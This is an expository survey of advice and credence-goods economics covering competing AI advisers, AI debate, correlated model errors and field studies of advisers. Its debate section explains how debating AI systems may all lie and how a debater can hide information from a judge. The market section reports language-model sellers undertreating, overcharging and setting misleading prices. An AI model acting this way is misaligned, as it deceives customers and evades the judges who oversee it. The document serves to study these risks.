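A user could benefit without knowing the weights, since the argument requires only that they exist. But these tests measure average error, whereas the theorem requires a small error for every action in every state. A rare case in which all the systems are badly wrong would barely affect the average but could still make ε large.

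The researchers also computed equilibria for small markets with up to six systems, three to five states and three to nine actions. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, but sometimes equaled it. Adding a second system usually helped a lot. These calculations used payoff tables, so they don't show how companies or deployed AI systems behave. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria of such games are hard to compute and that their analysis assumes users interpret every answer correctly. They also expect models without commitment, such as cheap talk, to become more relevant as AI agents change over time.

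*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that with many users, a similar guarantee holds for every user if companies can tailor their systems to each one. If each company has to offer everyone the same system, users learn nothing useful in some equilibria. A company may withhold information that would help most users because it dislikes what a few of them would do with it.

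### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue before a human judge, each aiming only to win. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a version in which the systems know the right answer and mainly prefer that the judge pick theirs. They also have a slight preference about whether she is right, which depends on whether they are friendly or hostile to her.

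A single hostile system can argue for a wrong answer until the judge believes it. With several systems, the result depends on whether their number is even or odd. The systems choose between two answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and then argue for their choice. The judge picks the answer with more supporters because they present more arguments. A tie goes to the answer that is easier to argue for. The systems on the winning side share the credit.

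| | Two systems | Three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Truth easier to argue, systems slightly hostile | All tell the truth | All lie |
| Falsehood easier to argue, systems slightly friendly | All lie | All tell the truth |

With two systems and a truth that is easier to argue for than the falsehood, the truthful system wins any disagreement, so even hostile systems tell the truth. With three, one side always has a majority. If the first two disagree, the third decides which of them wins and shares the credit with that one either way, so it lies if it is slightly hostile. The second system anticipates this. If the first tells the truth, the second does better by lying and sharing the credit with the third than by telling the truth and sharing it with both. The first system would then lose by telling the truth, so all three lie.

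Debate can therefore make hostile systems honest, but adding one more system can undo that. The exact pattern is probably too fragile to use in practice, because it depends on a judge who adds up arguments without considering that the systems selected them, and on systems that foresee every later move.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can serve another purpose even when the verdict is correct, because it usually has many honest ways to win and can choose among them. In the debate protocol they analyse, a system has to report probabilities accurately, but only within a tolerance. It can use this leeway to convey a little information about an unrelated question in each round, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small deviations that persist across rounds, which reduces this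 freedom but doesn't eliminate it. Their result covers how much information the system can convey, but not whether that information changes a judge's mind.

### Advisers with the same training

Collina and colleagues give one reason to expect that a user's values will lie near the convex hull. If every developer aims at those values and errs in a random direction, the errors will tend to cancel out. For ten possible actions and ten states, their formula implies that 415 systems are enough to give the plain average a 95% chance of being within 0.1 of the user's payoff for every combination of action and state. This assumes that the errors are independent. If all developers train on similar text and reward similar answers, part of the error will be common to every system, and adding systems won't remove it.

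The same problem arises when a principal averages estimates from honest advisers. If each has an error with variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

This is what she would get from n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent advisers.

| Advisers consulted | Worth, if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
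| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

With a correlation of 0.5, any number of advisers is worth less than two independent ones.

Language models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A principal who consults several of the best models, even from different companies, may therefore get less independent advice than it appears, and the models' agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

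## Experts who both diagnose the problem and sell the remedy

A principal can learn to discount a bad adviser if she finds out afterwards what she should have done, as Sobel's intelligence chief does after each convoy. The buyer of a credence good gets much less feedback. For example, a patient could have ten operations that relieved her pain and still not know whether she needed any of them.

In the models of advice and delegation, the expert's bias b is fixed. When he also sells the remedy, his bias depends on how much more he earns from one treatment than from another, so the right prices can remove it.

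### Two problems and two treatments

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a customer has either a minor problem or a serious one and knows only the probability h that it is serious. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, and an expensive one fixes either. The expert posts a price for each treatment, and the customer decides whether to go to him. If she does, he learns which problem she has, treats her and charges her.

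| | She has the minor problem | She has the serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the cheap treatment | Solved | Not solved: undertreatment |
| She gets the dear treatment | Solved, at needless cost: overtreatment | Solved |

The customer has reason to complain in only one of the four cases. The expert can also cheat her by *overcharging*, which means giving her the cheap treatment but billing her for the expensive one. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources, whereas overcharging only moves money from the customer to the expert, unless customers who fear it stay away.

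Two rules can protect the customer. Under *liability*, the expert must solve her problem, which rules out undertreatment. Under *verifiability*, she can see and prove which treatment she got, so the expert cannot overcharge by billing for a different one. A mechanic provides this proof when he hands over the part he replaced. Neither rule forbids overtreatment, and she still cannot tell whether she needed the treatment. But an expert who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat, since he can bill for the expensive treatment without bearing the cost of providing it.

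### Why equal mark-ups make him honest

Suppose only verifiability holds. Let the treatments cost the expert c and C and let their prices be p and P, with capitals for the dear one. If he earns more on the dear treatment, he sells it to everyone, and if he earns more on the cheap one, he sells that to everyone. He gains nothing from a false diagnosis only if

P − C = p − c

The model assumes that he is then honest. A slight dislike of giving the wrong treatment would be enough.

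The expert has good reason to choose such prices himself, because customers can tell from his price list how he will behave. If solving the problem is worth v to a customer, the most he can earn per customer without competition, before allowing for what she could get elsewhere, is as follows.

| Mark-ups | What he provides | Most he can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The right treatment | v − c − h(C − c) |
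| Higher on the dear treatment | Always the dear one | v − C |
| Higher on the cheap treatment | Always the cheap one | (1 − h)v − c |

The first amount exceeds the second by (1 − h)(C − c), the added cost of unnecessary expensive treatments. It exceeds the third by h[v − (C − c)], the net value that undertreated customers miss. The expert bears both losses because customers who foresee them pay less.

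In their 2011 experiment, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter set the chance that a customer needs the expensive treatment (h) at 1/2, the value of a solution (v) at 10, and the expert's costs at 2 and 6. Prices had to be whole numbers, and each side got 1.6 if they didn't trade. The expert does best to charge 6 and 10. He then earns 4 on either treatment, and the customer pays 8 on average, which leaves her 2. If he charged 6 and 9 instead, he would look cheaper, but he would earn 4 on the cheap treatment and only 3 on the expensive one. He would therefore give everyone the cheap treatment, and the customer would pay 6 for an even chance of a solution worth 10, an expected loss of 1.

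Under liability alone, the customer expects to be charged the higher price whichever treatment she gets, and she will pay up to 8. The expert still gives the right treatment, because using the cheap one when it is enough saves him 4. His average cost is 4, so he again earns 4 and she again keeps 2. He overcharges everyone with a minor problem, but no customer who understands the market is worse off than she would be with honest bills. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think this may explain why some American health plans charge a fixed price per member.

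If neither rule applies, the expert gives every customer the cheap treatment and charges the price of the expensive one. A customer would pay at most 3 for that, so the expert would earn only 1. He gets more by not trading, so the market collapses. If both rules apply, he can earn more on the cheap treatment than on the expensive one without misleading anyone, for example by charging 7 for the cheap one and 9 for the expensive one, because he is not allowed to undertreat.

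### What can go wrong

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market solves the problem if customers are all alike, they stay with the expert who diagnosed them, and either liability or verifiability holds. If only verifiability holds, customers must also know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption.

Even a garage that charges the same hourly rate for every job may not have equal mark-ups once lost income from other jobs is counted. An unnecessary hour on one car adds to its profit if its mechanics would otherwise be idle, but if the garage is fully booked, that hour costs it an hour's income from another car.

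**Second opinions.** Under liability alone, a flat price makes customers with minor problems subsidise those with serious ones, which a competitor can exploit. Suppose competing experts charge a flat 4, their average cost, and each diagnosis costs the customer 1, so she pays 5 in all. A newcomer offers only the cheap treatment, for 2.50, and sends serious cases away. A customer who tries the newcomer first expects to pay 4.75, including the second diagnosis she may need. But the other experts now see only serious cases and must charge 6. Even once competition lowers the price of the cheap treatment to 2, she expects to pay 5.50, which is 0.50 more than under the flat price because some customers are diagnosed twice. With verifiability, experts can charge equal mark-ups on both treatments, which leaves no subsidy to exploit.

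The basic model assumes that diagnosis takes the expert no effort. When diagnosis does take effort, equal mark-ups give him no reason to examine anyone carefully, because he earns the same whatever he finds. A flat price with liability gives him a better incentive. If he doesn't examine his customers, he has to give them all the expensive treatment, which costs him 6 each, so a diagnosis saves him 2 on average.

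An honest expert may also be bad at diagnosis. If he is right 80% of the time and charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one, he leaves one customer in ten with an unsolved problem. A customer then expects a benefit of 9 for an average price of 8, and this net gain of 1 is less than she would get by staying away. He would have to be right at least 92% of the time for her to visit him. If he were right less than 60% of the time, giving everyone the expensive treatment would be better, so what looked like overtreatment would be sensible caution.

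An expert without competitors may serve some customers honestly and others badly when their risks differ. Suppose half of his customers have a 20% chance of a serious problem and the other half have an 80% chance. They know their own risk, but he can't tell them apart. If he treats everyone honestly at one mark-up, he can charge at most 4.80 above cost before the high-risk customers leave. He earns more, 5.60 per customer on average, by offering a choice between an honest service with a mark-up of 7.20 and the expensive treatment for 10 with no real diagnosis. Low-risk customers accept the honest service, which costs them 10 on average. It would cost high-risk customers 12.40 on average, so they buy the expensive treatment, which one in five of them doesn't need.

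In *Too Much or Too Little?*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023) also find that sellers discriminate through the amount of advice they give, and that this leads to overtreatment when customers differ mainly in expected treatment cost. Earlier work by Dulleck and Kerschbamer predicts undertreatment when customers differ in how much they value a solution.

### Separating diagnosis from treatment

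If one expert diagnoses the problem and another treats it, the diagnosing expert no longer profits from recommending the more expensive treatment. Many countries separate prescribing drugs from dispensing them for this reason. In Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, Iizuka (2007) found that prescriptions responded to differences in mark-ups, even after accounting for patients' health.

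But separating diagnosis from treatment usually means a second visit and some repeated work. With the numbers from the 2011 experiment, a seller who always gives the expensive treatment wastes 2 per customer, and one who always gives the cheap treatment wastes 3. Separation is worthwhile only if it costs less than the waste it prevents, and equal mark-ups could achieve the same result without a second visit. The case for separation is therefore strongest where nobody can observe or adjust the seller's margins.

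Separating diagnosis from treatment can also lose useful knowledge. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter cite a study by Afendulis and Kessler (2007), which found that combining the two made care for coronary artery disease more expensive but improved patients' health under some conditions. A diagnostician on a fixed fee also has little financial reason to be thorough, and if the people who provide the treatment pay him for referrals, he again gains from recommending it. The same choice between separating and combining roles arises when one AI system could both plan a task and carry it out.

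### The laboratory market

Field experiments with taxis, computer repairs and dentists can vary only a few conditions at a time. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter varied four in the laboratory, with 936 students in groups of four sellers and four customers. They varied whether liability applied, whether verifiability applied, whether customers could recognise sellers they had met before, and whether customers chose among the four sellers or were assigned one at random. The game lasted 16 rounds, and customers learned what they had needed only if a treatment failed.

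The table gives the results without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| Rule | Customers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

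Liability worked almost as well as predicted, but verifiability had no measurable effect, mainly because of how sellers set their prices. Only about 4% of their price lists had equal mark-ups. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These look fair because each side would have earned an average of 3 if sellers had been honest, but they earn the seller 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. Under verifiability, 39% of sellers gave the cheap treatment every time, and 16% always gave the right one.

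Customers might have protected themselves by refusing such prices, but they learned slowly. Without liability, they earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by not trading. After a seller undertreated them, 32% traded in the next round, compared with 57% after a treatment that worked. Half of the customers had minor problems in each round and so couldn't discover that a seller was dishonest.

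Sellers who posted equal price lists weren't always honest either. Under verifiability, they overtreated 40% of customers with minor problems, compared with 5% for all sellers. There were too few cases to say much about why, but the assumption that an indifferent expert is honest looks doubtful.

Where customers had no other protection, reputation raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but didn't significantly improve efficiency. Competition lowered prices by about two units and brought in many more customers. But without liability or verifiability, competing sellers undertreated 73% of customers with serious problems, and efficiency was only 13%. With verifiability, competition raised efficiency from 16% to 34%, far below the level with liability alone. With liability, efficiency was already high, so competition mostly moved money from sellers to customers,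 who earned 4.56 per round instead of 2.12.

### Language models as sellers and customers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version of this market with the same costs and values, using copies of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in all eight roles. He gave the sellers either no objective or one of three: to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the total payoff of both.

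All the simulated customers bought when sellers were liable, and none did otherwise. Erlei also recorded how the sellers would have treated the customers who stayed away. With neither liability nor verifiability, sellers told to maximise their own payoff always undertreated and overcharged. Sellers given no objective also cheated heavily, while those told to be fair or to maximise the total payoff were mostly honest. Under verifiability, however, sellers told to be fair undertreated about half of the customers with serious problems.

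The sellers told to maximise the combined gain of seller and customer treated customers honestly under verifiability but overcharged 92% of the time under liability. When a problem is serious, the expensive treatment creates a net gain of 10 − 6 = 4, while the cheap one loses 2. When it is minor, the cheap treatment creates a net gain of 8 and the expensive one 4. A seller who wants the largest total therefore chooses the right treatment, and under verifiability he has no other way to cheat. Under liability he can overcharge, and his objective gives him no reason not to, because overcharging moves money from the customer to him without changing the total.

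The objective of maximising the total gives the seller no reason to overcharge either. With neither rule in place, sellers with the same objective could also have overcharged without changing the total, but they mostly charged honestly. An instruction to maximise the total doesn't specify how to divide the money, so small differences in the prompt may determine the split.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1. This time, sellers told to maximise the total were honest under liability too. With neither rule, they attracted nearly every customer in the one-round market by charging 2 and 6, just enough to cover their costs. Sellers who maximised their own payoff or had no stated objective always intended to undertreat and overcharge, and nobody bought from them.

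Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all customers came to trade, but the dishonest sellers did not become honest. Customers looked mainly at how low the prices were, not at which treatment earned the seller more. The next table compares efficiency in these markets with efficiency among the students in 2011, all with competition and without reputation.

| Sellers | Neither rule | Verifiability |
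|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 87% | 95% |

Verifiability helped the students but hurt most of the simulated markets. Reputation also had mixed effects. When customers could recognise sellers, total earnings rose if the sellers had no stated objective and fell if they maximised their own payoff. In the second case, customers kept returning to sellers who cheated them and earned about half of what they would have by staying out of the market.

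These simulations are weak evidence about real markets. Each used copies of a single model, so repeating a market 40 or 50 times shows how consistently that model responds to a prompt, not how a mixed population of sellers would behave. The researchers also told the sellers exactly what each customer needed and enforced the rules by removing the forbidden choices, whereas a real seller could misdiagnose the problem or dispute liability.

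Erlei's experiments with human customers are more informative. With neither rule, 66% of customers approached human sellers, but only 44 to 50% approached Claude when it played for its own payoff. Under liability, about 78% approached each kind of seller. In one version, Erlei gave Claude records of 300 choices by human customers and the prices they had seen. Under verifiability, Claude then charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which would earn it 2 either way, and customers approached it as often as they did human sellers. Claude gave every customer the cheap treatment, so those who read the prices as the theory recommends were misled.

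Showing customers the objective worked better than relying on prices. In a further experiment, human sellers could let Claude act for them and choose its objective, and most of them did. With neither rule, 80% of customers approached a seller when they could see the chosen objectives, compared with 66% when they couldn't. When the objectives were visible, the share of sellers who picked a model that maximised their own payoff fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who picked one that maximised the total rose from 20% to 58%. But the experimenter guaranteed that the displayed objective was the one in use, and customers outside the laboratory would need some way to check that.

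## Field evidence on financial and insurance advisers

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter could measure undertreatment in their laboratory market because they had assigned each customer's needs. Nobody has that information about real savers, and an investment that turned out badly may still have been a sensible recommendation. Economists have therefore looked for cases where they know what good advice would have been, or at least what the adviser thought it was.

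### Undercover clients

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained shoppers visit financial advisers and pose as clients with savings to invest. Some played clients who already held *index funds*, which track a whole market at low cost. Finance research suggests that the average investor should choose these over *actively managed funds*, whose managers charge more for selecting investments. Other shoppers played clients who had put 30% of their money into sectors with high recent returns, or into shares of their own employer, and asked about investing more in the same way. A control group played clients who held only cash and certificates of deposit.

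Advisers earn money when clients chase past returns, even though doing so is a mistake, and earn little from clients who keep index funds or their employer's shares. In an analysis of 204 visits, advisers encouraged index investors to continue about 28 percentage points less often than they encouraged return chasers, and discouraged them about 40 points more often. They also encouraged clients holding their employer's shares about 17 points less often than return chasers, which was good advice and also in the advisers' interest.

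Accounts of the study give different numbers of visits but similar results. In a statement to a forum on middle-class economics, Schoar (2015) described more than 250 visits in the Boston area. Advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of them and strongly pushed actively managed funds in 50%. *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar, 2025) covers a larger sample of 456 visits in Boston and New York, in which advisers recommended index funds 10% of the time and actively managed funds 50% of the time.

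In that sample, 70% of the shoppers said they would go back to the adviser with their own money. Schoar also describes an experiment in which employees in the Boston area watched a randomly chosen video of an adviser arguing for either active or passive investing. Employees who knew more about finance rated the passive advice higher, while those who knew less rated both about equally, and either video could sway them.

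The visits show that the advice matched advisers' financial incentives, but not that those incentives caused it. An adviser who believed in active management would also encourage bets on strong sectors, warn against holding too much of one company and argue against index funds.

A recommendation is harder to excuse when the product is *strictly dominated*, meaning that another product would leave the client better off whatever happens. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar's *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017) reports field experiments in which life insurance agents in India overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable, strictly dominated products that paid them high commissions. The agents also went along with uninformed customers' beliefs, even when those beliefs were wrong. A follow-up survey suggested that commissions were only part of the explanation, because some agents also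 had limited knowledge of the products.

### Cheap and expensive versions of the same bond

Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, studied convertible bonds that brokers sell to households. Cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical bonds were on the market at the same time, and many people bought the expensive ones. Brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the expensive versions.

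In a 2014 draft, Egan found that customers bought more of the expensive version, on which brokers earned a fee 1.12 percentage points higher, or an extra $112 on a $10,000 purchase. Some buyers might have missed the cheaper version because searching takes time, but in standard search models the cheaper version should still sell more.

The bond sales are better evidence of bias than the visits in Boston, because no opinion about the stock market could justify buying the more expensive of two identical bonds. A broker may not have known about the cheaper version, but ignorance alone doesn't explain why sales leaned towards the one that paid brokers more. Egan also estimated a model of how buyers and brokers find each other. According to Alpha Architect, an asset manager that summarised the paper, aligning brokers' incentives with their customers' would raise customers' returns by 0.95 to 1.20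 percentage points. Unlike the price comparison, that figure depends on the model.

Some products are bad investments even when no cheaper equivalent exists. In a letter to the American brokerage regulator FINRA, Vokata (2022) summarised her study of 28,000 "yield enhancement" products sold to retail investors. Their average expected and realised returns were both negative, so buyers would on average have done better to keep their money in cash. The fees built into the prices averaged 5 to 7% a year. She studied the products, not brokers' conversations with buyers, so her results don't show what the brokers believed.

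### What experts choose for themselves

Comparing the choices experts make for themselves with the advice they give can help separate bias from error, because an expert deciding for himself has no conflict of interest. If 0.3 were right for a biased surgeon's own knee, he would choose 0.3 for himself but recommend 0.4 to a patient in the same condition. An unbiased surgeon who reads every scan 0.1 too high would choose 0.4 for himself and the patient.

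*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) makes this comparison for Canadian financial advisers. A 2018 draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues lists earlier comparisons in other trades. Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that estate agents leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' and sell them at higher prices. One would expect this from how agents are paid. If an agent keeps 1.5% of the price, waiting for a buyer who will pay $10,000 more earns him $150 on a client's house and $10,000 on his own. But agents may also be more patient sellers than their clients, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

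Other experts also make similar choices for themselves and for others. Dvorak and Norbu (2013) found that mutual fund company employees invest their retirement savings disproportionately in their own firm's expensive, actively managed funds. Dvorak (2015) found that consultants who design pension plans give clients plans similar to those they offer their own employees. However, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) report in *Costly Financial Advice*, an early version of the Canadian study, that where the plans differ, the clients' funds are more expensive.

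The Canadian advisers worked for two firms that sold mutual funds from many companies. They earned commissions and had no legal duty to put clients first. The 2018 draft covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients from 1999 to 2013.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average rank of funds bought, by past year's return (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
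| Yearly turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly expenses of the funds | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Yearly return relative to benchmarks, after all fees and commissions | −3.22% | −3.01% |

The last row shows a shortfall against benchmarks with similar risk, so investors could still make money in a good year. Before fees, neither group's returns differed significantly from the benchmarks. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the funds' fees, which the advisers paid too. Commissions on their own purchases added about 0.66 percentage points a year to the advisers' returns after other charges. The funds were still a bad deal for them, though slightly better than for their clients.

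To test whether advisers caused the resemblance, or whether clients had chosen their own funds or picked advisers who already thought as they did, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the business. Most of those who stayed with the firm moved as a group to the same new adviser. Before the move, only about 1% of a client's purchases matched a purchase of the same fund by the future adviser. Afterwards the share rose more than fourfold, almost to its level with the old adviser. Advisers clearly influenced what clients bought, although about three quarters of clients' fund purchases were of funds their adviser neither held nor was buying.

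### Whether the advisers were pretending

Advisers might have bought expensive funds to win their clients' trust. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if he showed it to them, but he might have wanted to be able to say that he owned the funds he sold.

More than 400 advisers in the data stopped advising, and nearly 90% of them kept a portfolio at their old firm. They traded more often than before and kept buying actively managed funds with above-average past returns. These funds were as expensive as before compared with others of the same type, which suggests that the advisers had not bought expensive funds only to impress clients.

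The link between an adviser's return chasing and his clients' was about three times as strong among advisers whose own portfolios were largest, relative to the money they managed, as among those whose portfolios were smallest. One would expect the opposite if advisers were pretending, because such a pretence costs an adviser more when his own portfolio is larger.

An adviser who was pretending would also have no reason to buy bad funds that his clients didn't own. But the funds that advisers bought only for themselves had higher fees and stronger past returns than those they bought for clients. The advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

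Together, these tests make it hard to explain the average adviser's behaviour as pretence. He seems to have believed in what he sold. If a client had asked which investments the adviser himself owned, the answer would have been honest but misleading.

The belief doesn't seem to have come from the job either. Some of the advisers had earlier been clients of the same firms, and they chased returns slightly more before they began advising than after. People who think that choosing funds takes skill may be more likely to become advisers.

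Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out conflicts of interest. Some advisers may respond to commissions even if the average one doesn't, and advisers elsewhere may behave differently. A firm could also profit by hiring advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds. Comparing the advisers' own investments with their advice would not detect this bias, because it would lie in the hiring. This is unlikely to explain the Canadian results, because the advisers were franchisees and the firms checked little more than their licences. But clients did not avoid the expensive advisers, since advisers who bought high-cost funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than others.

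### Trades that paid only the adviser

Linnainmaa and colleagues wrote more about conflicts of interest in the 2015 version, where they concluded that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. Their evidence came from funds with a deferred sales charge, which held nearly two thirds of clients' money. When a client invested $10,000 in one, the fund company typically paid a commission of $500 immediately and $50 a year afterwards. A client who sold early paid a charge that shrank each year and disappeared after seven years.

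Once the deferred charge had expired, the adviser earned more by moving the client to another fund than by keeping her in the old one. A new fund of the same kind would bring the adviser another $500, and a fund without a deferred charge would typically bring $100 a year instead of $50. Clients' sales of the old funds jumped at exactly seven years, but their sales of funds without the charge did not.

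The data don't support the idea that clients were waiting for the charge to expire so they could spend the money or change their investments.

| | At seven years | In other months |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers who bought another fund | 88.5% | 70.9% |
| Buyers who chose the same type of fund | 87.6% | 37.5% |

Most clients therefore swapped one fund for a similar one. Only 17.7% of the switches at seven years led to a new deferred charge, compared with 78% of earlier switches. Advisers usually preferred the higher yearly commission to locking a client in again. The direct harm to clients may have been small, mainly extra tax outside retirement accounts and, in some cases, another seven years with an exit charge.

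Linnainmaa and colleagues judged advisers' beliefs to be more important than their pay. Differences in advisers' pay accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in how much their clients chased returns, and adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 11.2%. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because both figures reflect only differences between advisers. If commissions pushed all advisers equally towards expensive funds, neither figure would show it.

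The two findings are consistent if an adviser's beliefs determine what kind of fund he recommends and his commission affects when he recommends a switch. He would need much less bias to recommend swapping one fund for a near-copy than to recommend a strategy he thought was bad.

### Disclosure, fiduciary duty and bans on commissions

Disclosure seems to have done little when advisers could get around it. Anagol and colleagues studied an Indian rule that required agents to disclose their commission on one product. The agents switched to recommending other products with high commissions that they didn't have to disclose. Germany required advisers to explain at the start of a session how they are paid, but Schoar said this had no noticeable effect, since an adviser can bury the fee in other information. Both failures are separate from the laboratory finding that advisers exaggerate more after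 disclosing a conflict.

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. In the American visits, advisers with this duty were less likely than brokers to talk clients out of index funds or to reinforce their mistakes. The duty may have improved their advice, but people who already favour index funds may also be more inclined to become fiduciary advisers.

A 2007 court ruling forced firms to convert some of their brokerage accounts into advisory accounts, which carried a fiduciary duty the firms had not sought. *The worst of both worlds?* (Boyson, 2019) found that such firms still had many conflicts of interest: they owned fund companies, sold insurance and received a share of the revenue from funds they recommended. They appeared to charge ordinary clients more than independent advisers did. They also put advisory clients into the same underperforming funds that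 they sold to brokerage clients, though in a share class meant for institutions. A duty to act in the client's interest probably achieves less when the firm can keep selling the same products.

Banning commissions goes further. Australia adopted a ban in 2012 and Britain in 2013. In the United States, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect such measures to achieve less than policymakers hope. A ban would remove the reason for the switches at seven years, but an adviser who puts his own savings into expensive funds would presumably still recommend them without a commission.

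It might not even make advice cheaper. The Canadian market already has funds that pay no commission, and an adviser who sells one can charge a regular fee to the client's account instead. Clients save money only if that fee is lower than the commission or the adviser recommends a cheaper fund.

The remedy for advisers' mistaken beliefs would be better training or stricter licensing. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that regulators would then have to decide what counts as good advice, which would limit investors' choice, and that higher barriers to entry could make advice more expensive. Commissions may still matter in the long run if advisers who believe in expensive funds depend on them to earn a living. None of the Canadian tests addresses that possibility, because commissions were available throughout the period.

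Bans could also change who gets advice. The median client in the Canadian data had about C$23,500, on which a yearly commission of 1% comes to C$235. A client who never notices that amount in her fund's expenses might refuse to pay it as a bill, and an adviser might not want so small an account for that fee. Schoar predicted in 2015 that the British ban might favour advisers who belong to a fund company over independent ones, or lead to new forms of side payment. She preferred a stronger fiduciary duty.

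### Conflicted advice compared with no advice

Real clients are less well protected than the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model. Advice can't make that listener worse off on average, because she understands the adviser's bias and can ignore him. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Chalmers and Reuter (2015), in which funds sold by brokers or accounts directed by advisers did worse than the alternatives investors chose themselves.

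That doesn't show what the advised clients would have done on their own. People who manage their own investments may know more about investing than advised clients do, but many also trade too much, chase returns and pay for active management. Among the Canadian advisers' clients, those who reported moderate or high financial knowledge paid higher fees than those who reported little, so the advisers weren't reserving the most expensive funds for the least informed.

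Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) argue that an adviser may also give a nervous client the confidence to invest at all. Suppose a diversified portfolio earns 4 percentage points a year more than a savings account, and using an adviser reduces the client's return by 3 points. She still gains 1 point if she would otherwise have left her money in the bank. If she would otherwise have bought an index fund that matched the portfolio at almost no cost, she loses nearly all of the 3 points. The best that shoppers who already held index funds could reasonably expect was advice to change nothing.

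## Field evidence on doctors, dentists and repairers

Financial advisers and researchers can disagree in good faith about what a saver should buy, but there is less room for disagreement when a laptop has one loose part or a taxi takes a longer route than necessary. Several groups of economists have therefore sent undercover customers to drivers, repairers, dentists and doctors with problems to which the economists already knew the right solution.

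### Undercover customers

**Taxis.** For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013), undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides in Athens. They travelled in threes, leaving the same stand for the same destination a minute or two apart. Each carried a hidden GPS logger so the researchers could calculate the length of any detour and the correct fare. Two passengers spoke Greek. One of them only named the destination, and the other added that he didn't know the city. The third said the same as the second in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek tariff either.

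Most taxi drivers gave honest service, but some exploited whichever kind of ignorance they saw. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that both passengers who said they didn't know the city got detours about twice as long as the local's. About one foreigner in five paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about 5% of the others. On average, 1.3 km of a 12.7 km ride was unnecessary, which cost the passenger about €0.86 at the daytime tariff.

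Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues reported in a 2011 working paper, based on 174 rides, that drivers cheated passengers in suits more than those in casual clothes. In the published version, which covered twice as many rides, passengers' apparent income seemed to have no effect.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, took identical laptops with loosened memory modules to 119 German repair shops. The loose modules kept the laptops from starting, but a repairer only had to push them back in. Of 30 shops surveyed later, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose, so incompetence is unlikely to explain a large bill.

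Customers who said nothing about the cause paid €38 on average. The typical diagnosis fee was about €36, and 42% of these shops charged more, so Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that roughly 40% of prices suggest mistreatment. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts a shop as dishonest if its normal diagnosis fee is above average, even if the shop charged for nothing else. Only a few shops claimed to have done unnecessary work, though others may have padded their bills without listing any such work.

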